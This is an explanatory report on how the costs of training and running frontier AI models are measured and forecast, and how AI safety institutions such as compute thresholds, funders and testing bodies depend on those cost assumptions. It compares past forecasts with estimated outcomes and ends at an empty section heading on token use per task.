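# Designing AI safety institutions for uncertain training and running costs

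## Training costs, running costs and the institutions that depend on them

AI safety institutions are the laws, company policies, corporate structures, funding programmes and testing bodies meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Most are only a few years old, and many were designed around an assumption about money. A law may cover only models that take a very large amount of computation to build, on the assumption that few people can afford to build one. A grant programme may use today's prices to budget for experiments two years away. But the costs of building and running AI change quickly, and in 2026 some components rose while others fell. Anyone designing such an institution has to know which cost the design depends on, and what would stop working if that cost changed.

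Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. The size of a run is the total FLOP it uses. Developers do many smaller runs as experiments before the final run, which produces the model they release. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

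Inference means running a model after training, to answer a question or carry out a task. Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Training and inference now overlap somewhat. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever worked, so this kind of training includes a great deal of inference.

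Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer with a better training recipe or cleaner text can match last year's model using fewer FLOP on the same chips.

### Renting chips, buying them and spreading their price

Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. A developer can rent them by the hour or buy them. A buyer still has the chips after the run ends, so charging the whole purchase price to one model would overstate its cost. The usual remedy is to amortise the price, which means spreading it over the chip's working life and charging the run for the share it used.

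The choice matters a lot. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the final run used up only $40 million, electricity included. In their method a chip loses value because newer chips do the same work for less, at a pace that leaves about 72 percent of the value after a year. For the hardware alone the charge comes to roughly

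amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip loses value. Because this rate is continuous, it is slightly higher than the 28 percent lost over a full year. The same researchers also tried multiplying chip-hours by public cloud rental prices. That gave costs about twice as high on average, and they trust it less for individual models because large developers mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms.

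Which figure to use as the cost of GPT-4 depends on the question. The $800 million indicates who could have built the cluster, and the $40 million is what OpenAI gave up by using it on this model instead of something else. For newcomers who own no chips, the relevant figure is the rent, and these may be the people a regulator is worried about.

Rent varies with the length of the contract. *Adding It Up*, published by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors in October 2026, compared data-centre contracts by annual revenue per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Construction costs, spread over five years, were $8.6 million to $11.4 million on the same basis. A customer who wants a big cluster for only one training run may therefore pay several times the rate a long-term tenant pays.

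Chips also do not always lose value steadily. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes customers renewing contracts for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years before. Demand for inference had exceeded the supply of newer chips, so the older ones remained valuable.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP costs

As an illustration with round numbers, a training run might use 10^26 FLOP, a fifth as much as Grok 4's, on chips that each deliver 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour. That speed is around 40 percent of the H100's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for each other.

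- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4×10^14 FLOP per second = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish the run in a little over three months. Buying the cluster would cost $1.2 billion up front, assuming $40,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking. At the same assumed price, the amortisation formula gives a hardware cost of about $100 million for the run, before electricity.

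The $2 is the weakest of the inputs. SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers for its figure on one-year contracts. The news site EconoTimes compared two other measures in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), one built from actual transactions and one from advertised rates, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a reading for 28 November 2026. The same 69 million chip-hours come out like this:

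| H100 rental price | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | $2.00 | $140 million |
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $118 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $163 million |
| Transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $190 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $245 million |
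| Implied rental price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $205 million |

The best current estimate is about $205 million, though two measures from the same month differ by more than 25 percent. The market may also be weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the weeks before it was published. The H100 price was still rising in late November, but the rent on the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell 5.7 percent in a week, which is consistent with a glut that starts with the more expensive chips.

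Newer chips do not necessarily make the run cheaper, either. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on the same date, so it would have to do 3.2 times as much useful work per hour as an H100 to break even. Nvidia rates it at a little over twice as fast for 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who can train at lower precision may get a larger speedup.

All of these figures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, counting experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. A $140 million final run would then imply a total computing cost of $170 million to $560 million. Development also includes staff pay, which, with equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost of the four models they studied in detail.

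### Frontier run cost, fixed-capability cost and total compute spending

People who say AI is getting more expensive and people who say it is getting cheaper are often both right, because they are talking about different quantities.

Frontier run cost is the cost of the most expensive final training runs in a given year. Using amortised prices, Cottier and colleagues found that it grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016 on. Fixed-capability cost is the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability, such as that of GPT-4 in 2023. Total compute spending is everything a developer spends on computing, including final runs, experiments, data generation and inference.

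Fixed-capability cost follows a simple relation. The cost of reaching a level of ability is the number of FLOP it requires divided by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Algorithmic progress shrinks the numerator and cheaper computing raises the denominator, so the two gains multiply:

next year's fixed-capability cost = this year's cost ÷ (algorithmic progress × gain in FLOP per dollar)

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the required FLOP to a third each year and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP each year. The cost of training a model to a given capability then falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. A model that takes $140 million to train today would take $33 million in a year and about $1.9 million in three. If the cost of a frontier run also starts at $140 million but grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it reaches $1.9 billion in three years. Both can happen at once, since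 frontier developers mostly spend the savings from better methods, plus additional money, on a more capable model because matching last year's model is worth much less to them than beating it.

The 1.4 in that example corresponds to the long-run rate of hardware improvement that Cottier and colleagues used for depreciation. It probably understates recent gains because it leaves out the one-off savings from lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Dividing that by the 2.4-fold annual growth in cost would imply that a dollar buys about twice as many FLOP each year, but the result is rough because the two estimates cover different years and different sets of models.

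FLOP per dollar can also fall. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023, $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the range rose from $1.70 to $2.35, so a dollar spent on such a contract bought 28 percent less computing power. If methods were improving threefold a year, five months of progress would have cut the FLOP required for a given capability by 37 percent, and the cost of that capability would have fallen by only about an eighth. A budget based on the usual trend would have been well short.

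The cost of a given level of ability also falls at different rates depending on the ability. Epoch AI finds that the inference cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. A single rate for "the cost of AI" is therefore close to meaningless unless the task is specified.

Total compute spending can rise even if no single training run gets bigger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of that goes into training. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, which relies partly on press reports of the company's accounts, research and training made up about 42 percent of Anthropic's expenses and inference about 28 percent. At the Chinese developer Z.ai, inference made up only 3 percent of expenses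 in the first half of 2025. Developers with similar research programmes can have quite different total costs, depending on how many customers they serve.

The price a customer pays also doesn't reveal what inference costs the seller. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices plunged, which he attributed to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the fall in token prices may reflect real savings in computation, but some of it comes from sellers accepting lower margins, and that part could reverse quickly if the price war ended.

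### Institutions that rest on a cost assumption

Five kinds of institution depend on these quantities.

- A law that places duties on training runs above a set number of FLOP, a compute threshold, rests on the assumption that dangerous abilities take at least that much computation and that only a few well-funded developers can pay for it.
- A company's commitment to add safeguards or pause when its models reach a stated level of ability rests on the assumption that the company can afford the safeguards and the delay, and that rivals cannot reach the same level for much less.
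- A corporate charter that gives a nonprofit or a group of trustees power over a developer rests on the assumption that the developer can raise the money for its next models without trading that power away to investors.
- A safety funder's multi-year budget rests on the assumption that the money will still buy enough computing, staff and access to study models that matter by the time the grantees spend it.
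- A testing body's plan to examine every important new model rests on the assumption that there will be few such models and that running each one through a thorough test will stay affordable.

The same price change can help one of these institutions and hurt another. When training a model to a given ability gets cheaper, a safety funder's grantees can build their own models to study, but developers who stay under the legal threshold can also reach that ability. When the frontier is expensive, the testing body's list stays short, but the developer with the unusual charter has to ask its investors for more money.

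Four planning cases cover the main ways costs could change. In Trend, the cost of a frontier training run and the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keep changing at their recent rates. In Rise, reaching the frontier becomes much more expensive than the trend implies, or the capital for it becomes scarce. In Collapse, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls much faster than the trend, so many more actors can train capable models. In Shift, single training runs stop growing while spending on research, reinforcement learning and inference keeps rising.

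## Forecasts of training costs compared with actual costs

Researchers and executives have been forecasting the cost of frontier training runs since 2018. Forecasts that extended the growth of the 2010s were hundreds or thousands of times too high. Later forecasts based on cost data have been much more accurate so far. Over the same period, developers' total spending on computing exceeded many of the sums predicted for a single run, so a forecast can look badly wrong or quite accurate depending on whether it is compared with the cost of one run or with total spending.

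### The 3.4-month doubling

In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated the computation used for well-known AI results going back to 2012. Where it could, it counted the operations in the model. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation of about a third. The computation used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI did not forecast costs, but it estimated that the hardware used for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars. Because the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware, OpenAI thought there was room for several more years of growth.

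Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anybody could pay for that. He started from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and put its cost at about $10 million including experiments. Computation per run was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The conversion contains a small slip. Done correctly it gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, which hardly matters here.)

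Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. If the trend continued, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently told a House committee that he expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware, but by Carey's estimate companies would be unable to fund it for that long.

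The trend ended long before anyone reached those limits. Carey's growth rates imply that the largest training run would cost $270 million to $590 million by mid-2020. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was $4 million, including experiments. Carey's rates imply $39 billion to $270 billion by mid-2023, the end of Brockman's five years, but GPT-4 had cost $90 million, measured the same way as GPT-3.

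So Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it didn't end for the reason he gave. A likely explanation is the low starting point. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, and researchers could multiply that by a hundred or a thousand without spending much by the standards of a large company, but they could do this only once. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reported a slower rate, a doubling about every six months (fourfold growth a year), from a 2022 study led by Jaime Sevilla, who now directs Epoch AI. Over five years, fourfold annual growth makes a run about 1,000 times larger, compared with 100,000 times for tenfold growth.

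In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast training spending for a model of when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated how much a company would be willing to spend on a whole AI project and what share would go to the final training run. From this, she assumed that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars, and that spending would then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

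Cotra's forecast of training costs for 2025 was close, but her growth rate looks too low. She had costs doubling every two years, or growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, while they have so far grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that rate continued, costs in 2030 would be about 14 times her forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a similar finding, that Cotra underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, a measure that also counts cheaper chips and better methods.

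In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, Lohn and Musser (2022) set out to show how soon the growth in training compute would become unaffordable. They assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and that its price would stay constant. Starting from the cloud provider Lambda's 2020 estimate that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train, these assumptions lead to a training run costing about $30 trillion, the entire annual output of the US economy, in late 2026. No company has spent anywhere near that much on a training run.

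### Forecasts made after GPT-4

In April 2024 Meyer reported an Epoch AI projection in which the hardware cost of the most expensive run reaches $140 billion by 2030. The projection extends a trend of cost roughly tripling each year, with computation growing fourfold and efficiency improving 1.3-fold. Sevilla called the median projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data" and did not offer it as his considered forecast.

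Cottier and colleagues, also mostly at Epoch AI, based their forecast on the amortised costs they calculated for 41 individual models released up to the end of 2023. Each model was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. On average, chips made up 44 percent of the cost, other server parts 29 percent, networking 17 percent and energy 9 percent. They found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

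That forecast is uncertain. The 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, which gives a range of $560 million to $2.3 billion. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost the researchers had to guess because Google doesn't sell them, raises growth to about threefold a year and the forecast to $2.6 billion. Small differences in the growth rate matter even more by 2030. Growth of 2.4 times a year from the same starting point gives $15 billion to $37 billion during that year, compared with the $140 billion in Meyer's article.

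Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made bolder forecasts. According to Meyer, he suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 he expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two years. In a mid-2024 podcast, reported in 3DTested's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he said that current models cost about $100 million and that some in training cost "more like a billion". He thought the figure could reach $10 billion or even $100 billion in as little as three years, or by mid-2027.

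CNAS, a Washington think tank, forecast that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 within five years, or roughly a factor of four each year.

### What the largest runs have cost

Developers almost never publish the cost of their largest training runs, so most figures for actual costs are also estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 and released it in February 2025. Based on satellite images of the data centre and other evidence, Epoch AI assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, the cost most likely lies between $200 million and $750 million.

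The training run for Grok 4 (July 2025) would have cost about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation. Reinforcement learning could make the cost much higher, because chips do less useful work per hour while a model generates text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5 to 20 percent utilisation for reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's operations were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, the run would have cost about $1.7 billion.

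The training costs of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are close to the trend Cottier and colleagues found, unless the higher Grok 4 figure is right. Extending that trend to each model's date, and doubling the result to convert from amortised to rental prices, gives about $445 million for GPT-4.5 and $610 million for Grok 4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a partly independent check, reports that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, which is slightly slower than that trend.

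The best-known published cost is at the low end. In its December 2024 technical report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff and the purchase of the cluster. At $40,000 each, the 2,048 chips would cost around $80 million, about fifteen times the stated figure.

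The $5.6 million is still the right number for testing forecasts of the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. GPT-4's final run cost about $80 million at rental prices, and V3 was at least as capable. If training costs had fallen fourfold each year, as CNAS forecast, a GPT-4-level model would have cost $6.8 million to train when V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the forecast, if anything, slightly underestimated the decline.

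### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the first broad statement from a leading developer about the size of its recent training runs, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Some AI laws use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning.

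A run of that size would cost about $205 million at the H100 price of late November. A large share of reinforcement learning would raise the cost, perhaps to $500 million. Using 8-bit arithmetic would lower it, because a chip can then do about twice as many operations per second. Either way, many frontier models of 2026 seem to have cost less than Grok 4 did a year earlier. The cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model of early 2025, is consistent with this. According to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model used under 10^26 FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and that future models would be much bigger.

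However, a claim about "most" models could be true even if the most expensive ones were well above the line, and those determine the cost of frontier runs. Kaplan gave no totals for individual models. It's also unclear how to count the cost of a model that learned partly from the outputs of a larger one, since training the larger model may have helped make the smaller one cheap.

Vladimir_Nesov, who estimates model sizes as a hobby and replied to backslashN, thinks the disclosure is compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, but he halved his estimate of the computing power used for the Opus 4 series. For Fable 5.0 he uses a figure of 3×10^26 FLOP, which would cost $420 million at $2 per chip-hour. An earlier calculation on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* gave Mythos about 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, using the equivalent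 of 200,000 H100s for three months. Renting that many chip-hours would cost $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion. Kaplan's remark about outside estimates makes the lower figure seem more likely.

The same remark casts doubt on counts of large models. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If its compute estimates for closed models are too high, its count will be too high as well.

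### Forecasts and outcomes side by side

The last column shows the forecast divided by the outcome, so a figure above 1 means the forecast was too high. Outcomes for GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 are calculated at rental prices.

| Forecast | Quantity forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's five more years of the OpenAI trend, at Carey's growth rates (2018) | Largest run in mid-2023, with experiments: $39–270 billion | GPT-4: $90 million | 400 to 3,000 |
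| Cotra (2020) | Largest final run in 2025: $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars | Grok 4: $0.7–1.7 billion | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Lohn and Musser's assumptions (2022) | Largest run in late 2026: about $30 trillion | Highest outside estimate for Mythos: $1.3 billion | Over 20,000 |
| Amodei (August 2023) | A run in 2024: over $1 billion | GPT-4.5: $390 million | About 2.6 |
| Amodei (August 2023) | A run by 2025: $10 billion | Grok 4: $0.7–1.7 billion | 6 to 14 |
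| Epoch AI projection in Meyer (April 2024) | Largest run in 2030: $140 billion | **Date not reached** | None yet |
| Cottier and colleagues (2024) | Largest final run at the start of 2027, amortised: $1 billion | **Date not reached**; trend compared with GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 | 0.4 to 1.1 so far |
| CNAS | Fixed-capability cost after five years: one-thousandth | **Date not reached**; trend compared with DeepSeek-V3 | 1.2 so far |
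| Amodei (mid-2024) | Largest run by mid-2027: $10–100 billion | **Date not reached** | None yet |

The date in Cottier and colleagues' forecast is less than a month away, and whether they are right may depend on a single training run. Anthropic has postponed a larger run until January 2027, and Vladimir_Nesov guesses that it will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP. Renting the chips for that run would cost about $2.1 billion at $2 per chip-hour, and the run would cost roughly half as much at amortised prices. A run would have to be several times larger to reach the $10 billion that Amodei forecast by mid-2027.

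### The split between final runs and the rest of the budget

Final runs are a small part of what developers spend on computing. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the FLOP its released models used. They divided this estimate by the company's spending on computing for research and development (R&D), shifted by one quarter because companies pay for a model before they release it.

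| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Some of these shares are uncertain. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending is the estimated cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. The OpenAI figure depends on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure is one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two, so it counted $2 billion of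 research spending in 2024. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

These results suggest that R&D computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. That is well above Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4, but the two ranges don't directly conflict. Cottier and colleagues count only work towards a particular model and rely on evidence from older models such as GPT-3, while Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers do. The higher range is therefore better for estimating what it costs to stay at the frontier. On that basis, a developer whose final run costs $140 million spends $600 million to $1.5 billion on R&D computing.

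A company that follows the frontier might avoid much of this expense. It can read what others publish, train on the outputs of their models, or skip ideas it knows have failed. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in how companies split their spending, since a follower should spend relatively more on final runs and less on exploration. MiniMax's split fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The question is still open because the comparison covers only three companies and has wide error bars.

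### Total spending

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, including $1.8 billion for inference. It has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Anthropic started later, but its spending has grown faster. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at $433 million in 2023 and growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference, based on projections that The Information reported late that year.

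Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a news item on a company filing. This was 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter. It included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Part of the increase therefore comes from higher prices, and Anthropic's computing power has grown by less than its spending. Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

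That quarter's spending would have paid for 48 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $205 million each, or about 20 at $500 million each. Anthropic's final runs must be a small part of its budget unless one of its undisclosed totals is very large. This looks a lot like the Shift case, but one company's statement about "most" of its models in one year is not enough to establish that, especially with a larger run scheduled for January.

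Single runs have clearly cost less than the highest forecasts. Total spending has exceeded some of those forecasts but not others. OpenAI and Anthropic each now spend well over Amodei's $10 billion on computing in a year, but his $100 billion is about twice OpenAI's 2026 commitment, and Carey's $200 billion is about four times that commitment. The extrapolations of the 3.4-month doubling were too high for both total spending and single runs.

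### How the choice of quantity changes the verdict

GPT-4 has at least six published costs, and all of them could be right:

- $40 million for the final run, amortised (Cottier and colleagues)
- About $60 million to rent the hardware for the final run on a long lease (*Report on Frontier Model Training*)
- $90 million for hardware over the whole development, experiments included (Cottier and colleagues)
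- "More than" $100 million, from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who didn't specify what it covered (Meyer)
- About $500 million for the investment needed to produce such a model (*Report on Frontier Model Training*)
- $800 million to buy the hardware (Cottier and colleagues)

The highest of these figures is 20 times the lowest. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, a 20-fold increase takes about three and a half years, so two people who agree on every fact but measure cost differently can disagree by that much about when training will cost a billion dollars. Measured by purchase price, frontier training probably passed a billion dollars in 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. OpenAI spent far more than that on R&D computing in 2024. Cottier and colleagues' date of early 2027 may well be about right for the amortised cost of a final training run.

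Whether Amodei's forecasts were too high or too low depends on which cost they are compared with. Cottier and colleagues read his $1 billion for 2024 as an amortised cost, which made it too high. But as a forecast of hardware purchases it was too low, since the 40,000 to 100,000 chips behind GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.6 billion to $4 billion at $40,000 each. His $10 billion for 2025 was 6 to 14 times the rental cost of Grok 4, but closer to the $8 billion that the 200,000 H100s in the higher estimate for Mythos would cost to buy. He was talking about what a model costs "to train", which more naturally means rental or amortised cost, so his forecasts should be judged against those costs even where the purchase price is closer.

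The same mistake can make AI look too cheap. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers one final run, while OpenAI's $5 billion covers a year of research, so comparing them makes DeepSeek look 900 times more efficient. The like-for-like comparison is with GPT-4.5's $390 million, which is 70 times DeepSeek's figure, and GPT-4.5 was a larger and more capable model. If DeepSeek's final run was 10 to 23 percent of its R&D computing, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all of that computing would have cost around $25 million to $58 million. A regulator who wants to know whether a newcomer could build such a model from scratch should start from that range and add the cost of staff. The $5.6 million figure is closer to the cost for a newcomer who already knows how to train the model.

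## Forecasts of the cost of running models compared with actual costs

Forecasts that AI would get cheaper to run were right about the price per token, but many buyers' bills rose because the buyers moved to models and tasks that use far more tokens. A forecast of inference costs can refer to the price per token, the cost of a completed task or the total bill, and one can rise while another falls.

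### Price per token, cost per task and the total bill

The three measures are linked by simple arithmetic:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

total bill = cost per completed task × number of completed tasks

In this invented example, every attempt succeeds. The price per token falls tenfold in a year, but the buyer switches from a chatbot to an agent, which works through many steps on its own and uses 30 times as many tokens per task.

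| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | One-tenth |
| Tokens per task | 100,000 | 3 million | 30 times |
| Cost per task | $1 | $3 | 3 times |
| Number of tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times |
| Total bill | $1,000 | $15,000 | 15 times |

The buyer may be happy with this because the agent does more valuable work. But a budget that assumed a tenfold fall in costs would cover less than 1 percent of the second year's bill.

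The cost of completing a task also depends on how often the model succeeds. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the average cost and success rate of several models on two kinds of task, answering questions about a codebase and writing tests. Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.35 per attempt and succeeded 15 percent of the time, or $2.33 per success. GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 and succeeded 40 percent of the time, or $4.75 per success. The weaker model is cheaper per success on these figures, which assume that spotting a failure costs nothing and that a failed task will eventually succeed on another try. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs about $36 with Gemini 3 Flash and $17 with GPT-5.4.

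### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. For each score they chose on six benchmarks, they listed every model that reached it more cheaply than any before, then fitted a constant yearly rate of decline to those prices. For example, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, and the fitted rate was 40-fold a year.

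The low end of the range rests on better evidence than the high end. Recomputing the rates from Epoch AI's table shows that the 9-fold yearly fall comes from six prices over 19 months for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a general-knowledge test. The 900-fold fall comes from four models over seven months for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the yearly rate assumes it would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

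Epoch AI still listed the range among its key findings in September 2026, but the newest model in the data dates from February 2025. The analysis also excludes reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They use so many more tokens than other models that Epoch AI considered comparing them on price per token misleading. Reasoning models have since become the standard kind of frontier model, so the range describes a market that has largely disappeared.

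In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) covered a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025, and included reasoning models. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. At a fixed score, that cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen.

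Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their figures are much lower than Epoch AI's because they counted the tokens models used, included far more models, and missed the earliest and possibly fastest price falls. The third reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median price fall rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it excluded data from before 2024. It's more likely that reasoning models' extra tokens used up part of the saving, that prices fell more slowly during 2025, or that Epoch AI's fastest trends depended on a few unusually cheap models. For planning, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year is the better estimate.

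Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers have published their parameters, to separate technical savings from thinner profit margins. Anyone can run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run them. The cost of the mathematics test fell 4.7-fold a year among open-weight models, compared with 11.7-fold for all models. The researchers attribute gaps like this largely to competition. They estimate that better methods cut costs about 3-fold a year and cheaper hardware about 1.4-fold.

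Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the highest score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The trend is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, but anyone who always needs the best model, including a testing body, should expect to pay more each year. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant.

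### How many tokens a task takes

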